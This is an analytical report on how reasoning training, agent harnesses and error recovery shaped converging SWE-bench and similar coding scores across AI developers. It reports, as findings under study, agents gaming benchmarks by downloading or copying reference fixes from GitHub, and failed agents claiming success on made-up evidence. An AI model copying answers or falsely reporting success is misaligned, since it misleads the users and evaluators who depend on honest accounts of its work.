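### Two recipes released on the same day

DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 are the clearest case of two developers reaching similar results by similar methods at the same time. Both models came out on 20 January 2025, as the blogger morluto noted in a review of the Kimi model. Moonshot posted the paper *Kimi k1.5* two days later. Unlike OpenAI, both companies published their methods in detail.

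| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text | Text and images |
| Examples before reinforcement learning | Thousands of worked solutions | A small set of worked solutions |
| Comparison between attempts | Reward minus group mean, divided by standard deviation | Reward minus group mean |
| Separate network to predict rewards | No | No |
| Reward for mathematics | Fixed rules | A trained model that reasons before it judges the answer |
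| Reward for code | Tests | Tests |
| Reward for shorter answers | No | Yes, after an initial phase |
| Order of problems | No special order described | Easier problems first, then harder ones |

The central step is almost the same in Moonshot's and DeepSeek's methods. In the example with two successes out of eight, Moonshot's method would give advantages of +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. DeepSeek's method would compute the same values and then divide them by 0.433. Both teams also left out the "value network", a second model that older methods use to predict from a partial answer whether the attempt will succeed.

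DeepSeek and Moonshot gave different reasons for leaving out the value network. DeepSeek stressed that a value network is usually about as large as the model itself, and that its task is difficult because a reasoning model may later revise what it has written. Moonshot's researchers objected that a value network would penalize a wrong step as soon as the model took it. They wanted the model to explore wrong steps, as long as it recovered and reached the right answer, so that it would learn trial and error.

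The two teams made opposite choices on other points. DeepSeek avoided trained judges for mathematics, while Moonshot used one that reasoned before judging. In spot checks, Moonshot's judge was right about 98.5% of the time, compared with about 84.4% for a simpler judge that did not reason first. DeepSeek trained on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, whereas Moonshot excluded multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the right option after faulty reasoning. Moonshot also dropped any problem that a model could guess correctly within eight tries without reasoning.

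The models nevertheless performed about equally well. The figures for OpenAI's o1 below come from Moonshot's comparison.

| Test | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.4% | 79.8% | 77.5% | 5.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% | 2.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile among human competitors | 94 | 96.3 | 94 | 2.3 |
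| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 67.2% | 65.9% | 62.5% | 4.7 |

An AIME exam has 15 questions, so even the widest gap in the table is less than one question. The LiveCodeBench scores are harder to compare because DeepSeek used problems from August 2024 to January 2025, while Moonshot used problems from December 2024 to February 2025.

Experiments in the two papers help explain why different recipes gave such similar results. DeepSeek trained a smaller model on mathematics to compare GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that does use a value network. PPO did much worse at its default setting but came close to GRPO after tuning. Moonshot found that its method needed less training to reach the same accuracy than one that learns only from the best attempts and does not make failed ones less probable. The choice of algorithm therefore seems to matter less than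 checking answers reliably and learning from failures as well as successes, as both recipes did. But these were small experiments by the developers themselves, and neither team tried the other's full recipe.

DeepSeek and Moonshot both built on years of published research, and both knew about o1. DeepSeek had also published GRPO in 2024. The two teams could hardly have copied each other's finished training method, but they started from the same research and were trying to match the same rival.

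### How much reasoning adds to coding scores

When OpenAI launched o1, it compared the model with GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, in simulated Codeforces contests. GPT-4o had a rating of 808, in the 11th percentile of human competitors. The early o1-preview reached 1,258, and the full o1 reached 1,673, in the 89th percentile. But contest problems require short, self-contained programs, and success on them does not necessarily carry over to finding a fault in a large project.

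DeepSeek's scores for successive versions of R1 show how differently the two kinds of test can respond:

| Version of R1 | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first worked examples | 57.5% | 1,534 | 39.6% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 63.5% | 1,687 | 44.6% |
| After training on about 800,000 further examples | 64.6% | 1,746 | 45.6% |
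| Final model, after a second round of reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 2,029 | 49.2% |

The first round of reinforcement learning added 5.0 points on SWE-bench Verified. Two independent scores at this level must differ by about 6 points to be distinguishable, so this gain could be due to chance. The full rise of 9.6 points exceeds that margin, but it also includes the effects of the further examples and of training on general requests. DeepSeek itself said that R1 had not improved hugely on DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary model, in software engineering.

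Moonshot produced a version of Kimi k1.5 that reasons only briefly. It scored 47.3% on LiveCodeBench, about 15 points below the version that reasons at length. The comparison is rough because the two versions were tested on problems from different months. The brief version was also trained partly from the longer one, so it already had some of the benefit of reasoning training.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 74.9% with reasoning and 52.8% without it. At the lower score, GPT-5 would have been far behind Claude Opus 4.1 that week instead of nearly tying it.

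Extra reasoning helps less once a model already reasons at length. Raising GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning setting from "high" to "extra high" improved its score by only 1.4 points, well within the error of a single run. This fits OpenAI's earlier finding that o1's accuracy on mathematics rose steadily only when the computing power per question was repeatedly multiplied.

Anthropic's models do not follow the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 nearly tied with GPT-5 even though Anthropic had switched extended thinking off. In online discussions of METR's tests, one observer said that reasoning seemed to help OpenAI's models, but not Anthropic's, on agentic software tasks, in which a model takes many actions by itself. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, disagreed, saying that its highest thinking setting made a difference in his work. Both comments are anecdotal, but the first is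 consistent with the August 2025 scores.

One possible explanation is that a model still reasons when extended thinking is switched off. It writes some reasoning before each action, and over dozens of actions this adds up to a long chain of thought. A model that has learned to work this way may gain little from separate thinking at the start. If so, comparing the model with the setting on and off measures the value of extra thinking time, but not what the model learned from reasoning training.

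Extra reasoning may even make results worse. Claude Opus 5 reportedly scored lower on FrontierCode at a higher effort setting than at a lower one. A model that reasons longer may change more code than the task requires, which might lead maintainers to reject its patch, although a small drop could also be due to chance. The benchmark's main scores don't show any such decline because they use each model's best setting. Both January 2025 papers describe a milder form of the problem. DeepSeek found that R1 reasoned excessively about simple questions, and Moonshot introduced its reward for shorter answers because its model's responses kept getting longer during training.

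### Whether the timing fits the clusters

All seven developers had a reasoning model by the end of February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 nearly tied about five months later. One would expect this order if reasoning had helped developers reach similar scores. Rivals could also catch up with a new method quickly. DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 scored nearly the same as o1, and their developers needed about 130 days from the release of o1-preview.

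The order in which developers adopted reasoning does not predict who did well at coding, though. Anthropic was the last of the seven to adopt it, but by August 2025 it had matched OpenAI, which had been first. DeepSeek's R1 was among the best models at contest problems in January 2025, but it solved fewer than half of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, so reasoning alone was not enough to reach 75%.

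A method that spreads in four or five months can keep developers within a few months of each other, but it cannot explain releases only days apart. It also explains less about the later clusters, because reasoning was no longer new by then. *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, counts extended reasoning among the core functions that developers put in place between roughly 2023 and 2025.

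Scores on SWE-bench Verified kept climbing until the summer of 2026, by which time every leading developer had been training reasoning models for at least a year. Some of that rise may come from memorized answers, and some from better reasoning training. Another likely source is more training on software engineering tasks, which DeepSeek's researchers wrote in January 2025 that they were leaving to future versions of their model.

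## Tool use and the software around the model

With reasoning training alone, DeepSeek's R1 solved fewer than half the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. To fix a bug in a large project, a model must also find the fault by sending commands through the harness.

### One task from report to patch

Before the model starts, the tester prepares a container, an isolated software environment that holds the project as it was before the fix. Epoch AI examined the container for one Django task and found a Linux system, Python 3.6, the libraries Django needed at the time, and Django's code reset to the version before the fix.

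The table below shows the steps of a task from the mathematics library SymPy. The file view and the edit come from an example in *SWE-agent*, and the other steps illustrate a typical run.

| Step | What the model writes | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | A plan, and a command that lists the project's folders | The list of folders |
| Search | A command that searches for the name of the equation solver | The matching files and line numbers |
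| View | A command that opens `solvers/diophantine.py` near line 401 | Lines 401–409 of 3,093 |
| Reproduce | A short script that solves an equation like the one in the report | The script's wrong answer |
| Edit | The thought that all powers in the equation must be the same, and new text for lines 404–407 | The updated lines |
| Test | Commands that run the script again, then the project's existing tests | The new answer and a list of passes and failures |
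| Submit | A command that ends the run | Nothing |

The harness then compares the edited project with the original. The difference is the patch, according to EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, the documentation for a 50-task version of the benchmark.

Real runs are longer and less tidy. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest model tested typically took 70 to 74 steps per task. The study classified each step by phase, such as finding the fault, reproducing it, fixing it or checking the fix.

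The model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness resends the conversation each time. If the instructions take up p tokens and each step adds k tokens, the model processes np + kn(n−1)/2 input tokens over n steps. With 800 tokens of instructions and 500 new tokens per step, 50 steps require about 650,000 tokens and 100 steps about 2.6 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total, although providers charge less for text the model has already processed.

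### From special tools to a plain command line

The first tests on SWE-bench had no such loop. Software picked out the files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote a patch in one go. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the original benchmark this way, and 12.5% with the SWE-agent harness, released in 2024.

SWE-agent proposes that language models need different tools from human programmers. Its search command returned at most 50 results, its file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and its editor rejected changes with certain errors, such as invalid syntax. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with these tools and 11.0% with an ordinary command line. Marie quotes a larger gain of 10.7 points, but that compares SWE-agent with a command-line version that had no worked example to follow.

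GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer tasks with a badly designed search tool (12.0%) than with no special search tool (15.7%). The tool showed results one at a time, and the model tended to page through all of them until it used up its budget or context window.

*SWE-MILE* (2026) reviews other teams' designs. AutoCodeRover let the model search by class and method, while OpenHands offered a large, extensible set of tools. Agentless replaced the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating the problem, fixing it and validating the fix.

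In 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line. Gulati (2025) found in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* that the central loop takes about 100 lines of code. The project's download page, PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent*, reports scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. The team says models have become capable enough to do without most of the special tools of 2024.

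Fan and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, with one large exception. They gave four models either a full set of tools for reading, searching and editing, or only the command line, and ran them on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Full set of tools | Command line only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3, 30 billion parameters | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron 3, 120 billion parameters | 44.0% | 42.4% |
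| Nemotron 3, 550 billion parameters | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, 128 billion parameters | 68.6% | 45.4% |

The smallest Nemotron kept calling tools it had used in training, which the command-line version did not have. The largest combined several operations into one command, and its cost per task fell by half. Mistral's model was the best of the four with full tools but lost 23 points without them, and a third of its command-line runs ended before it had edited any file. Besides having general ability, a model evidently must have learned to work through the interface it gets.

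Simple harnesses also depend on a large context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. mini-SWE-agent never shortens the conversation, so a long run can overflow the window. In Fan and colleagues' tests, shortening or summarizing old text raised the average score by 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. With a 20,480-token window, *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 by using a harness that trimmed old output and responded to stalled work.

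Improvements in the models themselves account for most of the progress since 2024. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of a set of 300 tasks using a plain command line, while Claude Opus 5, also using a plain command line, solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's test. The two task sets differ, but special tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by only 7 points, far less than the gap between the two models.

### Turning old code changes into training tasks

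A model can practise this work if each task comes with a running copy of a project and tests to check the result. Developers can build such tasks in the benchmark's own format. They take a change that a project's maintainers accepted, restore the code from just before it, install the libraries of that time and select tests that fail without the change and pass with it. The model then attempts the task through a harness, and the developers use reinforcement learning to reward patches that pass the tests.

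Old code needs old software, which makes the environments laborious to build. One Django task from 2015, for example, requires Python 3.5. But many tasks can share most of their setup. The 850 Django tasks in the original SWE-bench need only 12 different sets of libraries. Epoch AI used this overlap to cut the storage for 2,290 tasks from 684 to 67 gibibytes. It could then run all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in about an hour on one machine with 32 processor cores.

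Even at that speed, one such machine would need more than five days to run eight attempts at each of DeepSeek's roughly 8,000 bug-fixing problems. A developer can spread this practice over many machines, but it still requires far more equipment than checking answers to mathematics problems.

Accepted changes with good tests are also in limited supply. Developers can create many more tasks by adding bugs to working code until some of its tests fail. The original code shows that each task can be solved.

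Openly documented training sets, including DeepSeek's, follow the same basic format. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) lists SWE-Gym (2024) and SWE-smith (2025) as training environments that also combine containers with tests. These examples do not show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do in private, but they suggest why developers could raise their SWE-bench scores at the same time without sharing secrets, since each can use the benchmark's design to build training tasks.

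Training can also make a model dependent on one harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models trained on recorded runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. The mini-SWE-agent team recommends its simple loop for training partly to avoid this.

### One model in several harnesses

Much of the evidence for large harness effects comes from single runs, so a difference between harnesses can be ordinary run-to-run variation. Liu and Han therefore ran each harness again with nothing changed and used the result as a yardstick. They tested seven models in mini-SWE-agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source program OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the typical effects were:

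| Change between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Different harness | 13% |
| Different model | 26% |

Four of the models also attempted the other 447 tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons on those tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. On the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5's result changed by at most one task when Claude Code ran without its editing tools, without its command line or in a version from a year earlier.

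A few pairings of model and harness did affect scores. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode does not let a model continue a response that reaches the length limit. Responses reached the limit in 34 attempts, and 33 of those attempts failed. On the hardest tasks, however, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

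Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks. They ran three models in three harnesses.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. The task explained 32%, and nearly all the rest was variation between runs. These were strong models that could solve almost all of the benchmark, so a better harness could not raise their scores much.

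*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on longer work, with a series of requests on the same project. It compared mini-SWE-agent with three other harnesses, and none of them gave any of the four models a higher success rate. Brand and Denain's 2025 estimate that a good harness can add up to 20% therefore looks too high for most current models with ample context windows.

Harnesses differ more reliably in token use than in score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites an extreme case from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another, a gap of about five tasks, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

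Internet access can affect scores far more than the choice of tools. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the original fix in 71% of attempts. During work on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are almost 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, which is more than the gap between competing models in most launch tables.

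### Different models in one harness

Testing models in the same harness, rather than each in a custom one, sometimes widens the gaps between their scores and sometimes narrows them. This suggests that custom harnesses can hide some differences between models and create others.

Vals AI runs one such test, using mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, reports another in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. CAIS used Terminus-2, a harness that also offers only a command line.

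| Models and benchmark | Published scores | Published spread (points) | Scores in one harness | Spread in one harness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 (SWE-bench Verified) | 76.2%, 80.9% | 4.7 | 76.4%, 76.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (SWE-bench Verified) | 76.2%, 76.3%, 77.2% | 1.0 | 76.4%, 69.8%, 70.0% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 (SWE-bench Pro) | 57.7%, 53.4% | 4.3 | 50.5%, 56.7% | 6.2 |
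| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 (SWE-bench Pro) | 57.7%, 51.6% | 6.1 | 50.5%, 51.4% | 0.9 |

The near-tie in Google's comparison table from November 2025 disappears when all three models use mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 in the developers' own figures but trails it in CAIS's test. The 6.6-point and 6.2-point gaps are both statistically significant.

The two sets of scores differ in more than tools. Vals AI mostly uses each provider's default settings, which may specify less reasoning than a developer chooses for a launch. CAIS also removed the projects' later history and blocked GitHub, so agents could not easily look up the answers.

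A harness can suit some models better than others. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, its score rose from 50.5% to 54.7%. The score of the smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. OpenAI may have trained these models mainly with Codex's tools, which would put them at a disadvantage in Terminus-2. CAIS did not publish a matching test of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, so it is unclear how much that model would have gained.

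In Vals AI's tests, however, two models scored lower in their developers' own harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in Codex and 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Claude Code and 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent. The runs in the developers' harnesses were much shorter. GPT-5.5 took less than two minutes per task in Codex and about seven in mini-SWE-agent, so it may have reasoned less in Codex.

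Two testers can get different scores even with the same harness. The SWE-bench team's "Bash Only" leaderboard, introduced to compare models fairly, also uses mini-SWE-agent. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists its top ten models, which scored between 70.0% and 76.8%. Vals AI's scores for the same ten differ from these by 2.1 points on average and by up to 3.4. Claude Opus 4.5 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.2 points on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard but trails it by 1.8 on Vals AI's. Different reasoning settings may contribute, but differences of this size are also normal between repeated runs.

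On 12 February 2026, a week after Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Epoch AI upgraded its test's harness, containers and token limits. It then tested key models again, and their scores improved significantly. Because all three changed at once, we can't attribute the improvement to the harness alone. The token limit may have mattered a great deal. Earlier runs allowed 300,000 tokens per task, and the new limit is 2 million tokens plus 20 million that the model rereads from stored text. In Vals AI's tests, leading models typically use between 500,000 and a little over a million tokens per task.

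Epoch AI now gives every model a command line and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. This reduces the risk of favouring one company's training, but no single harness can remove that risk. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, Mistral's model led the largest Nemotron by 2.8 points when both had full tools but trailed it by 24 points when both had only a command line.

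## Recovering from errors during long tasks

A coding agent can take dozens of steps to fix one bug and can make a mistake at any of them. If it learns to notice and repair more of these mistakes, its score can rise a great deal. Better recovery is therefore a plausible reason why several developers' scores rose together, but recovery is harder to measure than reasoning or tool use.

### How errors add up over many steps

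Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. It then completes a 50-step task with probability 0.98^50 = 0.36. If it repairs 80% of its errors, the risk of lasting damage at each step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and it completes the task with probability 0.996^50 = 0.82. In general, with an error rate e, a repaired share r and n steps:

success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

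| Success per step | Errors repaired | Success on 50 steps | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | none | 36% | 34 steps |
| 98% | 40% | 55% | 57 steps |
| 98% | 80% | 82% | 173 steps |
| 99% | none | 61% | 69 steps |

The last column follows from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If p is the chance of getting through one step without lasting damage, the chance of completing the task falls to s at a length of ln s / ln p steps. When p is already close to 1, a small increase in p makes much longer tasks possible.

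The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, regardless of what happened before. But in the same paper's experiments, the models' accuracy changed over the course of a long task. An early mistake can also cause later ones. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench and found that in 31% of them the decisive error was an unverified assumption about the task or the computer. Later steps often made sense on their own but rested on that assumption.

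The calculation also assumes that the agent can detect its errors. In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2, its command to enter the project's folder failed without an error message, so it built the whole site in the wrong folder. It saw the first error at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project's history. In the typical failed run, the decisive error came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16. If an agent notices only half of its errors and repairs 80% of those, it repairs 40% overall and completes the 50-step task 55% of the time.

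Finally, the formula leaves out the effort that repairs take and counts extra steps only as added risk. In practice, extra steps can be useful. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On tasks that some agents solved and others failed, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6.

### METR's time-horizon study

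The best-known claim that recovery has improved comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), first published in March and later revised. The study used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from single decisions that take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which file probably contains a password, to tasks that take up to 30 hours.

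To measure difficulty, the team collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people, 2,529 hours of work in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 21 tasks without such timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the team fitted this curve to its results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

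Here t is how long the task takes a person, σ is the logistic function and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. This horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019), about 39 minutes for o1 and about 110 minutes for o3.

The study's 80% horizons are a rough check on the compounding calculation. If the risk of a fatal error were the same for every minute of human work, a model's 80% horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). METR found it was four to six times shorter. Length therefore explains only part of the failures, probably because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for a model.

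After reading transcripts, Kwa and colleagues concluded that the longer horizons seem to come mainly from greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. For example, GPT-4 Turbo added a stray backslash to a Python file and never managed to remove it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made several faulty edits to a file, but then stopped patching it and rewrote the whole file correctly.

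The team also took a random sample of failed runs from a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and the newer o1, and sorted them by main cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repeated failed actions made up 39% of the older model's sampled failures but 6% of o1's. If both models were equally prone to this problem, a difference this large would arise by chance only two or three times in 1,000 comparisons. But o1 gave up early twice as often, a category that includes submitting an answer without checking it, so it did not necessarily verify its work better. The two sets of failures also came from different tasks, since o1 failed mainly on harder ones.

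GPT-4 and o1 also ran in different harnesses. GPT-4 proposed one action at a time, while o1 proposed six, scored each twice and carried out the best. METR made this change because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. Comparing six options could by itself reduce repetition. Other software can also break an agent out of a loop. *Wink* (2026) tested automatic interventions in coding agents, and escapes from infinite loops made up 39% of the successful recoveries.

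METR's explanation is reasonable, but it is based on reviewers' reading of 63 failed runs and some further transcripts, not on a controlled test. The further transcripts came from groups of tasks on which newer models had already done much better. The failure counts cover only two models, both from OpenAI, so they can't show that OpenAI's rivals improved at the same time.

### Correction with and without new information

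A model can revise its work with or without new information. It can reread its answer and look for mistakes, or it can respond to a failed test or an error message that shows something is wrong.

Early research found that models were poor at the first kind of correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reviews this research and also cites a finding that leading models could not reliably spot mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases.

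Reviewing its answers can lower a model's accuracy. In a made-up example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then reviews all 100 answers. It corrects 30% of the 20 wrong answers, gaining 6 points, but changes 10% of the 80 right ones to wrong answers, losing 8. Its score falls to 78. If tests had identified the 20 wrong answers, it could have reviewed only those and scored 86.

These early findings concern models that researchers only asked to reconsider. Reasoning models came later, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its own results during reinforcement learning, so the weakness may be smaller today. But silent errors still cause serious trouble. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in customer service and other work with software tools. For example, switching on roaming for the wrong phone line still returns a success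 message. The researchers restored the situation just after each error and let 12 other models continue.

Even the best model fully recovered in only 16% of cases without help and 27% with repair instructions. In one of the three test environments, telling the models that an earlier action was wrong, or even which one, made almost no difference. Repair instructions raised the number of corrected errors from 10 to 70 out of 228 attempts. Some errors could not be fixed, and most models started from another model's mistake, so the 16% figure is not an estimate of how often agents recover in ordinary use.

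Agents recovered much more often in Gupta and Chandwani's *LH-Bench* (2026), which tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI on tasks such as turning visual designs into working websites. With automatic checks that described the problem and the required next step, agents recovered from 70.3% of the errors observed. Gupta and Chandwani found that the quality of this feedback mattered more than the number of errors. The two studies count recovery differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on what it learns about the error.

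The way feedback reaches the agent may also matter. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on coding tasks with a temporary fault. Adding a software layer raised the larger model's success rate from 50% to 100% but lowered the smaller model's from 50% to 33%. Each condition had only six tasks, so the smaller model's drop amounts to a single task.

Agents usually get better feedback when fixing bugs than when doing customer service, because they can run the project's tests and read the error messages. But passing those tests doesn't guarantee a correct fix. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed only small changes but that none of their 19 agents had solved. In ten of them, the best agents failed mainly because they changed the wrong part of the program's design, typically treating a symptom rather than its cause. Their fixes passed the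 tests they ran themselves, so they had no sign that anything was wrong.

### How training can teach recovery

Reinforcement learning on long attempts can teach a model to respond to feedback, even if nobody marks the individual mistakes. For example, a model might make eight attempts to fix the same bug, each beginning with the same faulty edit and then failing a test. In two of them, the model reads the error message, fixes the edit and passes, while in the other six it ignores the message and fails.

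DeepSeek's method reinforces the two successes and discourages the six failures, with advantages that add up to zero across the eight attempts. The faulty edit appears in all eight, so the pushes for and against it roughly cancel out. The useful response to the error message appears only in the two successes, so training makes that response more likely. Training can also reinforce running tests before submitting, if attempts that do so pass more often.

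A model can learn to recover from errors through practice only if it recovers in at least one attempt and the tasks are long enough for it to make mistakes and see their consequences. A model that practises only on short answers gets few opportunities to read an error message and try something else.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that training of this kind could explain why time horizons may have grown faster since 2024, but they did not compare models trained with and without it. Researchers were still studying in October 2026 whether training data made specifically for recovery helps. That month, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) set out to test this on agents that operate ordinary computer programs.

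### What transcripts reveal about recovery

Researchers can measure recovery more directly by counting errors in transcripts and checking what the agent did next. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) covers about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs by eight models. Successful runs averaged nearly as many errors as failed ones (2.09 against 2.71), but agents recovered from 95.0% of errors in successful runs and only 73.5% in failed runs.

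Part of that gap is built into the comparison, because a run with a serious unrepaired error usually fails. The rates for individual models are more informative:

| Model (developer) | Errors per run | Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per run (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.09 | 87.0% | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 Coder (Alibaba) | 3.04 | 83.5% | 0.50 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 2.97 | 70.2% | 0.89 |

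Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Coder had similar recovery rates, and more than half of the gap in their unrepaired errors comes from Claude making fewer errors. Nemotron 3 Nano was clearly worse at recovery. Agents recovered from 85% of mistakes in using commands but only 35% of network errors, which they often had no way to fix. An independent check would be valuable because a language model classified all the errors and Snorkel AI sells data and training environments to AI developers.

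Zhao and colleagues used a stricter procedure, in which a language model drafted the labels and two people checked every run. They tested models from seven developers in three harnesses. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs. Successful and failed runs showed visible signs of error about equally often. Agents responded to at least one of these signs in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs before the point of no return.

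The annotators chose that point in hindsight, as the step after which the agent never got back on track, which may exaggerate the contrast. The agents' behavior after that point is easier to interpret. Only 18% of the failed runs ended promptly. In 24%, the agent mostly kept trying to fix the wrong problem, and in 26% it claimed success based on made-up evidence.

Mehtiyev and Assunção measured how much of each run went into checking, such as running tests, but did not calculate recovery rates. More checking generally went with higher scores, with one striking exception. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 spent 39.3% of its steps on checks and solved 79.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while one built on ByteDance's Doubao spent 0.1% and solved 78.5%. The researchers classified steps by matching text patterns, which could have missed some of the second agent's checks. If the figures are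 roughly right, two developers' models reached nearly the same score with very different amounts of checking.

### Whether recovery improved at several developers at once

The most direct comparison between developers dates from August 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 nearly tied. In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, a company that builds AI agents, started models partway through Terminal-Bench tasks that the weaker GPT-4o mini had already failed. The models had to deal with the files GPT-4o mini had left behind and the record of its mistaken actions.

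The average score of the five models tested fell from 26.3% on the normal benchmark to 11.2% on the recovery test. Claude 4 Sonnet led the normal benchmark with 34.8% but came third at recovery, while GPT-5 scored 20.2% on the normal benchmark but came first at recovery. The test measures how well a model cleans up after another model, which is different from noticing its own mistakes. Letta also kept only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, which may have made the set harder. Still, the changed order suggests that leading developers' models were not equally good at recovery by the first near-tie.

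None of these comparisons follows successive models from several developers on the same set of errors. In June 2025, the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* noted that the field had no benchmark for how well agents recover from mistakes, whether their own or deliberately inserted. Recovery-Bench and SecondChance have since filled part of that gap, but each compares a group of models at one time, so neither shows how much any developer's models improved from one generation to the next.

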